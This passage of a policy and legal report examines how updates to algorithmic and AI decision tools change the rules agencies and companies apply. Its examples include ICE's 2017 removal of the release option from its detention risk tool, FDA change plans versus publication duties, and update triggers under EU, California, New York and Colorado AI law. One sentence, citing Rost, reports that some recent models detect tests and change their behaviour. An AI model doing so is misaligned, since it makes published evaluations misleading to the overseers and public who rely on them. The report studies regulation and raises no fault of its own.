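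A company that supplies a model to a government usually has no publication duty of its own under these laws, even if its update changes the rules the agency applies. The agency has the duty but may not know about the update. It can solve this only through its contract, by requiring a fixed snapshot of the model, advance notice of every change, and enough access to the old version to compare decisions before switching. The contract should also let the agency publish what it finds. Otherwise the agency could discover that a rule has changed and be unable to tell the people subject to it.

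## The 2017 change to the US immigration detention tool

In June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) edited the program that helps its officers decide whom to detain, so that the program could no longer recommend releasing anyone. The statute and regulations on detention stayed the same. This is the best-documented case of a government changing an operative rule through software. ICE knew about the change because its own staff made it, but the public learned of it a year later, from a news report.

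### A scoring program with four answers

ICE piloted the Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 and began using it nationwide in January 2013. After an arrest, an officer enters information from databases and an interview, and the program rates the person's risk to public safety and risk of fleeing as low, medium or high. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, describe how the first version scored criminal records. Up to 4 points meant a low risk to public safety, 5 to 11 a medium risk, and 12 or more a high risk. Most traffic offenses scored 2, but drunk driving scored 7, the same as homicide, so one drunk driving offense was enough for a medium rating.

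Each pair of ratings led to one of four recommendations:

- release
- detain, but offer release on bond (money that the person loses by missing a hearing)
- detain without bond
- leave the decision to a supervisor

The officer then recorded whether they agreed, and a supervisor made the final decision. Federal law requires ICE to detain some people, such as those with certain convictions, whatever their risk. For many others, officers must decide each case on the person's danger to the public and likelihood of fleeing.

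The Obama administration hoped the tool would reduce the detention of low-risk people, but it recommended release in only 0.6% of more than 200,000 cases between July 2012 and December 2013, according to Defense One (2018). ICE never validated the flight-risk ratings against outside evidence. Instead, ICE judged the tool by how often officers accepted its recommendations, which gave the agency a reason to change them when officers disagreed. Koulish and Evans count 19 changes to the algorithm between 2012 and 2016.

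### Removing bond, then release

*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) traces the two most important changes. In February 2015, ICE rewrote the scoring to match President Obama's new enforcement priorities, which included recent arrivals. The date a person entered the country then largely determined their flight-risk rating, and ICE removed the bond recommendation. Only people rated low on both scales could still be recommended for release.

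ICE removed the release recommendation in version 6.4, in June 2017. ICE said the change was meant to align its process with President Trump's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement, according to a statement quoted in Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). ICE's New York records show that the tool last recommended bond there on 13 February 2015 and last recommended release on 5 June 2017 (Hausman, 2020, *Declaration of David Hausman*).

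After the change, the tool could still refer cases to a supervisor, although headlines claimed that it now recommended detention every time. In 2018, it referred the cases of 144 of the 163 people in New York with low ratings on both scales. The referrals made little difference, because ICE released only five of the 163.

The case is some evidence of what happens after a tool's recommendations change, whatever the cause, and in particular of whether the officials with the final say compensate. But ICE officers may have followed the new recommendations because they knew what their superiors wanted, and they might defer less to a model that had changed by accident. The case is no evidence of how often retraining shifts a rule by accident, because the tool was rule-based and people changed it on purpose.

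### Decisions just before and just after the edit

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) estimates the effect of the 2017 edit using regression discontinuity in time. This method fits one trend to the release rate before 5 June 2017 and another to the rate afterward, and takes the gap between them at that date as the effect. A gradual change, such as a shift in whom ICE arrests, affects the slopes of the trends rather than the gap.

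Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. ICE had also made the tool refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, so it now recommended detention in more than nine of ten cases.

Hausman found that after the edit, officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse them when they did. If officers had been judging each case independently, they would have overridden many more of these recommendations, and the release rate would have stayed near 10%. Before the edit, they had rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost never a recommendation to detain, so human review was hardly ever a check on detention. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, ICE still released only 3% of the people the tool had recommended detaining, according to an inspector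 general's report summarized in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*.

Hausman's estimate relies on the assumption that nothing else affecting release changed abruptly on the same date. If managers had told officers that day to stop releasing people, the gap would include the effect of that order. Hausman also cannot separate the effect of losing the release option from the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores, and the records lack the demographic details needed to tell whether some groups lost more than others.

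### Why the lawsuit's figures are larger

Figures from a lawsuit in New York suggest a much bigger drop. The Intercept's *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm* (2020) reproduces the complaint, in which the release rate for low-risk people falls from about 47% to 3%. (The 47% includes people offered bond. Including them in the later figure makes it 4%.)

Both sets of figures come from Hausman, who analyzed ICE's New York data for the plaintiffs before writing his article. The complaint's percentages cover only people at one field office with low ratings on both scales, about 6% of that office's cases. They also compare long periods, and the "before" period starts in January 2013, when the tool could still recommend bond. The table uses the totals in Hausman's declaration and splits 2017 at the date of the edit.

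| New York field office | All cases | Released or offered bond | Cases rated low on both scales | Released or offered bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,159 | 40% | 151 | 56% |
| 2014 | 3,920 | 40% | 331 | 65% |
| 2015 | 1,926 | 8% | 124 | 24% |
| 2016 | 1,524 | 6% | 113 | 42% |
| 2017, to 5 June | 1,003 | 4% | 155 | 21% |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 6,901 | 2% | 322 | 4% |

Across all cases, most of the fall came in 2015, when ICE removed the bond option under Obama. The office also handled half as many cases that year, so some of the fall may reflect a different mix of people. Around the 2017 edit, the overall rate fell from about 4% to under 2%, which is a small drop in percentage points but proportionally similar to the halving in Hausman's article.

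### Officers changed before the software did

The table also shows that release was becoming rarer in New York before ICE edited the tool in 2017. Koulish and Evans found in their 2020 report that, for people the tool rated a low risk to public safety, staff there overrode it about 15% of the time in February 2017 and almost 40% of the time in May. The rate dropped quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release.

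One possible explanation is that ICE was arresting more low-risk people, so officers had more release recommendations to reject. But the New York records suggest that officers also became stricter. In 2016, the tool recommended release for 82 people with low ratings on both scales, and ICE released 47 people in that group. From January to 5 June 2017, the tool recommended release for 148, and ICE released 31.

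Hausman's estimate could still be right, because his method allows for a release rate that was already falling. But when a rate is falling fast, the size of the estimated gap can depend heavily on how many weeks of data are used to fit the trend. The early overrides also suggest that the edit reinforced a policy already taking hold, and that releases in New York might have kept falling without it.

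Koulish and Evans argue that officers in effect trained the tool by overriding it until ICE changed it to suit them. An ICE document on the 2014 scoring changes supports the general idea, since it lists closer alignment with officers' actual decisions as one aim of the changes. The evidence for 2017 is weaker because the overrides and the edit could both have been responses to the new president's orders, which ICE gave as its reason for the edit. Either way, an agency that measures a tool by how often officers agree with it would have counted the June edit as an improvement.

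### How the change came to light

Reuters reported on 20 June 2018, just over a year after the edit, that the tool no longer had a release option. Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (2018), which relayed the story, attributed a tripling of detentions in 2017 to the edit. This overstates the edit's role, because ICE had begun arresting more low-risk people months earlier.

Researchers began seeking records about the tool in 2011, when ICE was preparing the pilot, and obtained them after more than six years of requests, appeals and litigation. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) then made the scoring method public for the first time.

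The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for records of the changes and their results in July 2018. NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* recounts that ICE denied the request, and the group had to sue to get the data. It filed a separate case against the detention practice on 28 February 2020. By then, the tool had lacked the release option for almost three years and the bond option for five.

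Someone with live access to the tool's recommendations could have noticed the 2017 edit within days. Earlier that year, the tool had recommended release in about 15% of New York cases. At that rate, the chance of seeing 20 cases in a row without a release recommendation is about 4%, and the New York office was handling more than six cases a day. But ICE may not have had anyone watching. According to HSToday, the office responsible for overseeing the tool disbanded in January 2017, and ICE did not reassign its duties. The inspector general's page for *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used* lists as open a recommendation to assign those duties to a new office.

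A change in a learned system would usually be harder to detect, because retraining usually alters how often a model gives an answer without eliminating that answer. Suppose a retrained model recommended release in 13% of cases instead of 15%. To detect that drop reliably from monthly records, the New York office would need about 4,700 cases each from before and after the update. At its 2017 caseload, each set would take more than a year and a half to collect, and a change in the people arrested could still explain the difference.

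### The *Velesaca* case

The plaintiffs argued that the New York office had adopted an unannounced policy of detaining nearly everyone, violating its duty to decide each case individually. ICE denied that such a policy existed, and a senior official in the office swore that officers still considered each person's circumstances.

Judge Alvin Hellerstein sided with the plaintiffs in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, ruling orally on 31 March 2020 and giving his full reasons on 4 May. He wrote that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". ICE had pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with convictions or pending charges. Hellerstein replied that this could explain the drop in releases only if the share had changed sharply around 2017, which ICE did not claim. He also did not require evidence of a written policy, since courts can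 infer a policy from an agency's conduct, as in the *McLouth* case on the EPA's groundwater model.

The ruling was preliminary, so Hellerstein found only that the plaintiffs were likely to prove their case. He barred the New York office from applying release practices stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017. Those practices were already strict. The bond recommendation had been removed two years earlier, and in the months just before that date the office released or offered bond to about 4% of people, compared with 40% in 2014. The order covered only how the New York office used its discretion and did not require ICE to restore the release option in the software.

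The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) ended the original case on 10 March 2022. ICE agreed to make individual decisions, train its officers, record its reasons for each initial decision and share quarterly data on the results, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). These terms cover only people arrested by the New York office who have not yet had a bond hearing before an immigration judge.

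In March 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers went back to court, arguing that ICE had broken the agreement. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the office had released one person and offered no one bond, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Biden was president for most of that period, so the practice had resumed, or had never stopped, before Trump returned to office.

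Hellerstein later found that ICE was violating the settlement and ordered it to comply. According to Newsday, he wrote that the statistics indicated the office had not changed its policies or practices. His order keeps ICE under monitoring until its agents comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

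## Medical change control and publication duties compared

ICE needed no outside approval to edit its detention tool in 2017, a gap that medical device regulation would address. It also did not announce the edit, which publication duties would address. The two regimes developed separately, device regulation for products and publication duties for written rules, and few scholars have compared them.

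*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) offers a partial comparison by asking the same six questions about six ways of governing AI, including the FDA's regulation of AI devices and US state courts' use of sentencing tools such as COMPAS. The FDA's regime gets the top rating, "strong", for accountability and "adequate" for justifying its decisions publicly. Sentencing tools get "strained" on both, and also on whether defendants can challenge the result. Rost alone designed the questions and assigned the ratings. Sentencing is also a poor stand-in for publication duties, because much of the trouble there is that the vendor keeps its method secret. Rost's remedy for sentencing, forced disclosure and a structured right to contest, would amount to adding a publication duty.

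### What each regime requires

The table compares US law on device plans with the duties of US federal agencies. It marks what is law and what is only FDA advice.

| | Change plans for devices | Publication duties |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Patients' safety and the device's effectiveness | People's ability to know the rules, plan around them and object |
| What counts as a change | Law: for 510(k) devices, anything that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | Law: an amendment to a rule, general policy or interpretation |
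| Who decides | Law: the FDA authorizes the plan, and the manufacturer then applies it to each update | Law: the agency itself, subject to review by the courts |
| When | Law: before the manufacturer makes any change under the plan | Law: for binding rules, comment before adoption. Many other policies need only publication |
| On what evidence | Advice: tests against acceptance criteria that the plan sets in advance | Law: for binding rules, reasons and answers to significant comments |
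| What the public sees | Advice: a summary of planned changes and tests, and a label that describes each update | Law: the text of rules and of staff manuals that affect the public, apart from exempt material |
| After a breach | Law: the company generally may not sell the device, and the FDA can seek a seizure or injunction | Law: a court can set the rule aside, or stop the agency from using it against someone who had no notice of it |

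Device law sets strict rules for approval but leaves much of what the public sees to non-binding guidance. The publication duties are legally binding, but none requires an agency to test its software. The device guidance can also become binding, because section 515C lets the FDA require performance standards for changes made under a change control plan, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

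The regimes also define a change differently. Device law defines it by its effects, so a retrained model can count as a change even if every document stays the same. US rulemaking law is based on agency statements. The D.C. Circuit (2025) quotes the statute's definition of a rule as an "agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect". An agency that retrains a model could argue that it has made no new statement. A court might reject that argument under the binding-effect test from *McLouth*, but the argument would not be available to a device manufacturer.

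### One update under both regimes

Suppose a public body uses a model to decide which of 10,000 people get priority for home care. To test the model, social workers assess all 10,000 in full, and accuracy is the share of people on whom the model agrees with them. Retraining raises accuracy from 88% to 90% by changing 700 decisions, 450 from wrong to right and 250 from right to wrong. Of these changes, 500 take priority away from people who live alone, and 200 give it to people who live with someone.

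| Invented data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 10,000 people | 88% | 90% |
| Accuracy, 3,000 people living alone | 82% | 85% |
| People living alone who get priority | 1,500 (50%) | 1,000 (33%) |
| Other people who get priority, of 7,000 | 2,060 (29%) | 2,260 (32%) |
| People living alone who need priority but don't get it, of 1,200 | 120 (10%) | 320 (27%) |

The update is only partly a mistake. According to the social workers, 300 of the 500 people who lost priority did not need it, but the other 200 did.

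Suppose the public body had to follow a plan like a PCCP, although home-care allocation is not a medical device. If the plan required only that accuracy not fall, the update would pass. It would also pass if the plan required the same for people living alone, because correct refusals outnumber the new errors in that group.

To stop the update, the plan needs a limit on unmet need among people living alone. The share of them with unmet need rises by about 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 19, so the update would fail under any reasonable margin. With a limit on unmet need across the whole population, the result would depend on the margin. The rise is 1.6 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 2.7, which fits within a 3-point margin but not a 2-point one.

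Whether the plan has the right criterion depends on who wrote it. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider the race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age of the people a device is meant for, and other characteristics where appropriate. It doesn't list living alone, so whoever writes the plan would have to think of including it.

The outcome under a publication duty depends on how detailed the published rule is. If the body has published only that it allocates care "according to need", both versions of the model fit the text and there is nothing new to publish. The body might instead have published its factors and their weights, including that living alone raises the chance of priority by about 20 points. After the update, people living alone get priority only about 1 point more often than everyone else. If matched pairs confirm that living alone itself now counts for almost nothing,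 the body must publish the new figure, or it will be applying a rule that differs from its published one. Applicants could challenge it in either case.

Agencies can publish rules in this much detail. Engstrom and Ho describe how the US Social Security Administration replaced case-by-case judgments by vocational experts with guidelines known as "the grid", which went through notice and comment. But officials wrote the grid, so they knew what was in it. A model's weights have to be measured again after each update, which the US duties do not require, so the figure of 20 points could stay on the body's website for years after it stopped being true.

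### The detention tool under each regime

Neither regime governed ICE's 2017 edit in practice, so what they would have done is a matter of inference.

A plan like a PCCP would probably not have covered the edit. Removing one of the tool's possible answers is closer to changing its intended use than to retraining it, so ICE would have needed a new approval. A careful reviewer would have asked for evidence that people the tool would previously have recommended for release were dangerous or likely to flee. ICE had never validated the flight-risk ratings against outside evidence, so a reviewer applying that standard might not have approved the tool in the first place.

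A weaker reviewer might have accepted ICE's own measure, how often officers agreed with the tool, and by that measure the edit would have looked like an improvement. The reviewer's independence would have mattered even more, because an office under the same president would probably not have refused an edit meant to carry out his order.

A duty to publish the change immediately would have made it public in June 2017, a year before Reuters reported it. Lawyers could then have sued sooner. When they did sue in 2020, they won a first ruling in about a month. Publication alone would not have stopped the change, since ICE could have announced it, cited the president's order and carried on.

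Notice and comment might have delayed the edit by months, but only if a court found that the tool was binding on officers. That was uncertain, because officers followed its advice to detain much more often than its advice to release.

Blocking the edit might have preserved fewer releases than Hausman's estimate suggests, because officers were already becoming stricter. Neither regime covers a change in officers' habits when the software and the written policy stay the same. Publication seems more likely than change control to have helped, because it would not have depended on a regulator willing to refuse the administration. It probably would not have stopped the edit, but it would likely have led to an earlier lawsuit.

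### The case for approval in advance

The best argument for advance approval is that it requires evidence before anyone is harmed. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* notes that premarket review requires drug manufacturers to prove that their products are safe, whereas later enforcement often comes too late to undo the harm. In the home-care example, a good test would find the problem before 200 people in need lost their priority. They could appeal only afterward, and some would be too ill to do so.

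*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2019) proposes extending this approach well beyond medicine. Companies could not sell or distribute certain classes of new algorithms without approval from a specialist agency. Tutt argues that criminal law and lawsuits for damages cannot cope with the harms that complex algorithms cause. The proposal is about new algorithms, so it would still need something like a PCCP to handle updates without a full review each time.

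Advance approval should also make planned updates faster, but there is still little evidence that it does. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), a study of updates to FDA-authorized AI devices, identified only six devices whose manufacturers had retrained the model. That fits the idea that the old rules discouraged retraining, but the study relied on FDA approvals, so it could have missed retraining that companies recorded only in their own files. Few devices have approved update plans even now, and nobody has shown that those devices improve faster than others.

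The main weakness of advance approval is that it happens largely between a company and its regulator. The process is not entirely private, since Rost's high rating for the FDA partly reflects its advisory committees, public summaries and oversight by Congress. But patients cannot comment on an individual 510(k) plan before the FDA clears it.

This matters less when everyone agrees on the goal, such as detecting more cancers with fewer false alarms. It matters a great deal in home care, where people may disagree about whether a widow who lives alone should come before a man whose wife is exhausted from looking after him. A regulator's expertise in statistics gives it no special authority to decide that, but it partly does so when it approves a limit on unmet need for one group and not the other.

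### The case for publication

Publication lets the people affected dispute the goal. People who live alone might object that the social workers' assessments count help with washing and cooking but leave out the risk of falling with nobody to call an ambulance. If they are right, some of the 300 "correct" refusals were wrong, and the update's gain in accuracy is smaller than it looks, or zero. No test against the same assessments could have revealed this, however many groups it covered.

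Publication also helps people contest individual decisions. An applicant who knows that living alone counts for little can send other evidence of her need, such as a record of falls.

Rost's analysis supports this argument for simple tools. COMPAS is a statistical model that a trained reviewer could understand if it weren't protected as a trade secret. But Rost also argues that disclosure becomes less useful as systems become more capable, partly because some recent models can detect tests and change their behavior. Even honestly published test results could then give a false picture of the model.

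Even with ordinary models, a published text need not match what the system does. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that a US agency could satisfy a court by documenting how it designed, trained and tested a model, and the model could still go wrong later. In its hypothetical example, the Social Security Administration adopts a sound model for sorting disability claims, but the model degrades over time until it sends only claimants named Daniel to the slow track. The documents that justified the model would still accurately describe how the agency built it.

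The note therefore proposes duties that continue after a rule is final. Agencies would report each year on the models they use, their error rates, statistics on their decisions and any strange results. The public could challenge an agency's choice to keep using a model as well as its choice to adopt it. In the home-care example, if the body broke its figures down by household, its annual report would show that priority for people living alone had fallen from 50% to 33%, but the report might come eleven months after the update.

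Some of this is possible without a new law. The public can use the comment period to ask an agency to commit to regular reports, and can later petition it to repeal the rule. But according to the note, an agency could promise very little, and courts are highly deferential when reviewing a refusal to repeal a rule.

### Combining the two

The weaknesses of the two regimes are a reason to use both together. Tests can show whether a published rule matches the system's decisions, and publication lets the people affected scrutinize the choice of tests.

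*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) comes closest to proposing this. Caputo would have US agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies, and therefore requires a legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

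The trigger answers the argument that retraining involves no new statement. Deferring to audits is riskier because an audit, like a change plan, can miss changes that its standards don't cover. If the standards for the home-care model covered only accuracy, or accuracy by household type, the update would pass the audit and a court would be inclined to uphold it. The standards themselves would therefore need to go out for comment.

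The United Kingdom already links spending approval to publication in a modest way. Central government departments must publish records of the algorithms they use in making decisions, with exemptions for reasons such as national security. According to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025), the government then added compliance with this rule to its controls on departments' digital spending. This gives the rule some force because departments need money for new systems, but it probably has little effect on retraining, which may need no new spending approval.

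The UK requirement is also policy, not statute. Jones, writing for the Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, suggests making it statutory and cites Canada's directive as a model, although the directive is government policy too.

There are serious objections to combining the regimes. Device regulation works because the FDA is separate from the companies it regulates. If a public body builds a model, writes the plan for changing it and approves its own updates, nobody independent reviews them. A combined system would therefore need an outside reviewer, which costs money and might be excessive for a small town's home-care service. Approval could also make a political choice look technical, since officials could answer complaints about the 500 people by saying that the regulator had approved the update.

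The penalties do not transfer well either. Taking a faulty device off the market usually leaves doctors with other ways to treat patients. Suspending the home-care model could leave 10,000 people waiting, so returning to the previous version would usually be better than banning the model.

For public decisions about benefits or liberty, the stronger case is still for combining the regimes, because the home-care update can pass either one alone without anyone breaking a rule, and outside review can be limited to systems with serious effects. Medical devices need fewer publication duties, and the most useful one would be to publish the acceptance criteria and the result of each update.

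### Speed, secrecy and detail

A combined system would have to settle some conflicts, including one over speed. Caputo describes a recent US revision of the limit on fine-particle air pollution that took three years and changed one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Caputo also reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". If each high-impact system were updated once a quarter, full notice and comment on every update would mean 1,780 proceedings a year.

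Agencies could avoid most of these proceedings by consulting once on how far updates may change decisions, as suggested earlier for agency rules. In a combined system, that consultation would also cover the plan's acceptance criteria. Commenters would have to predict which groups might lose out, as manufacturers do now, but a charity for older people would be much more likely than a software engineer to mention living alone.

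Publishing can also conflict with the need for secrecy. Test cases have to stay hidden from the people who build the model, but the body can publish its criteria and results without them. Companies' concerns are harder to resolve, because a company that expected its whole plan to become public might describe its planned changes more vaguely.

Publishing the weights could also encourage people to game the system, for example by falsely claiming to live alone, though home care officials can check that claim. Keeping the weights secret would not stop everyone equally. Engstrom and Ho warn that large investment banks may be able to work out how a regulator's enforcement algorithm operates when smaller firms cannot. Families who can pay for an adviser might have a similar advantage in home care.

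The last conflict is over how much to disclose. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, study cases where users cannot tell why a system now gives a different answer to the same input. They argue that announcing every update would overload users, while announcing none would leave them relying on a system that no longer behaves as they expect. They propose disclosing changes that exceed a threshold, with different information for different readers.

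The choice of threshold can determine whether the home-care update is disclosed. The update flips 7% of all decisions, so a rule that required disclosure above 10% would not cover it. But it flips nearly 17% of decisions about people living alone, so applying the same threshold to each group would require disclosure. Public comment should therefore cover the threshold as well as the acceptance criteria.

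Ferrario and Hatherley also explain how disclosure can fail even when everyone means well. A body that never measured how much weight its system gives to living alone cannot disclose it. A manufacturer may measure the effects of an update but keep the results in files that doctors cannot see. And a doctor who can see the files may have no time to read them while treating a patient.

An auditor needs the full test results, but an applicant for home care needs only a sentence or two, such as "Living alone now counts for much less than it did before March." Both accounts should name the exact model version they describe. Abraham and Bucknall call a similar link "policy version-binding", in which a company ties a revised content policy to a specific snapshot and not just to its service as a whole. Without such a link, the applicant could not tell whether the published rule applied to her case.

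## When AI laws treat an update as a new system

A private company's hiring or lending model usually falls outside both device plans, which cover one kind of product, and publication duties, which bind public bodies. General AI laws cover some of these systems, and several specify which updates trigger a duty, such as a new assessment or a notice to customers. As of December 2026, only California's rules and the EU's rules for general-purpose models are in force. The others take effect between January 2027 and August 2028.

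### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A substantial modification makes a new assessment necessary. The definition in Article 3 of the Act covers a change to a system already on the market or in use if both of these are true:

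- The first assessment did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

A new decision rule does not meet this definition by itself. Suppose an update makes a hiring tool give less weight to experience and more to test scores. Different people get interviews, but if the tool is still accurate enough and passes its bias checks, the provider can argue that compliance is unaffected.

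Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, shows how many ordinary updates are hard to classify. In its main example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. That is likely to be a substantial modification, but these variants are less clear:

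- The retailer retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly across demographic groups.
- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings, without touching the code or training data.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

In June 2026, when Schnurr wrote, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases. The classification also determines who is responsible, because a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The retailer could therefore become a provider by moving a slider. A company can also become a provider without any technical change, if it uses a general-purpose chatbot to filter job applications.

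### Changes planned at the first assessment

Article 43(4) of the Act contains an exemption similar to a device plan. Changes that the provider determines at the first assessment and describes in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The paragraph mentions only systems that continue to learn after sale, but the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so retraining by the provider's staff should qualify too.

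Unlike the FDA's process, this one often has no outside reviewer. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and benefits, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it decides whether its own plan is good enough. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that plans for "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" might never assess its system again. Regulators can dispute such a plan later, but only if they learn that an update has caused a problem.

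A planned update to one AI system can also change how a second system behaves, even if nobody has modified the second. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different vendor, to raise alarms on the ward. The alarm system sets its thresholds using the risk scores. The first vendor recalibrates its model on more recent patients, as planned, which makes the scores more accurate for elderly people. But the second vendor tested its alarms with the old scores, so the alarms may now work less well. Neither vendor has clearly made a substantial modification.

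The Act's monitoring rules may help here. Providers must collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. High-risk systems must also log events automatically, partly to help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification. Providers must generally keep these logs for at least six months. That is short, since the public learned of ICE's 2017 edit only after a year. The logging article also does not explicitly require each entry to name the version that made the decision. Without version names, an investigator would struggle to separate decisions made before and after an update.

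None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

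Apart from systems meant for public authorities, which have their own deadline, a system on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Act's preamble, such a change is essentially the same as a substantial modification. The vendor of an older hiring tool therefore has a strong incentive to call every update minor. There would also be no earlier conformity assessment showing which changes the vendor had planned.

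### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must document them and, for the most powerful ones, assess and reduce serious risks. A company that modifies another developer's model can become the provider of a new model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

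A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. The table applies it to an invented model with 70 billion parameters.

| | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold for a modifier | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens | 3 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tuning would have to be about 1.7 million times larger to reach the threshold. Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 examples caused the emergent misalignment in GPT-4o described earlier. Changing a system prompt requires no training, so it can never reach the threshold, even if the change is as drastic as the one made to Grok's. A filter is usually a separate program or model, and retraining it doesn't change the main model's weights.

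Updates that use a lot of compute can also have small effects. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues retrained ordinary networks on slightly more data, the second training run was about as large as the first but flipped under 3% of decisions. The Commission's threshold does not cover such small classifiers, but the result illustrates why compute is a poor measure of how much a decision rule has changed.

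The threshold does have the practical advantage that a company can calculate it before training starts, without having to agree with a regulator on which behaviors matter. It is also used only to decide who has a provider's duties. It does not apply to the original developer, whose later training the guidelines treat as part of the same model's life. That developer must keep its documentation current. Developers of the most powerful models who signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to update their risk reports if further training or new tools materially change what a model can do. However, Abraham and Bucknall note that frameworks like these rarely define a "material" change.

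### California and New York

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to companies that train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. These companies must publish a report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons. National Law Review lists the reporting duty among those already in effect.

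SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report. Outsiders can read these criteria and check whether the developer follows them, but a developer can set them so high that few updates qualify.

California already had a definition of "substantial modification" that legislators could have used. A separate law, described in a bill summary published by CalMatters, requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data before each release or substantial modification. The term covers any update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. But such an update triggers only disclosures about training data, which would not reveal how the system's decisions had changed.

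New York's RAISE Act now uses the same trigger as SB 53. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, a rewritten version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new state office will be able to make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it might clarify which modifications count.

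The New York law also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it after any material change to its contents. The statement must give the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so a change to a model would not normally require a new one.

Both state laws cover the companies that train the largest models. New York's does not cover companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A hiring-tool vendor that rewrites the prompt telling such a model how to rank applicants has nothing to report under either law.

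### Colorado's material updates

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Legislators postponed its start date from February to June 2026, and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

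Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. It defines a material update as one that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use. The definition covers changes to software, model parameters and default settings. Bug fixes and routine maintenance are exempt only if they have no such effect.

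Of these laws, this one comes closest to regulating effective decision rules, because it depends on how an update affects the outputs. A new prompt or threshold can qualify as easily as a new model. The words "reasonably should know" mean that a developer cannot safely avoid the duty by refusing to test its updates.

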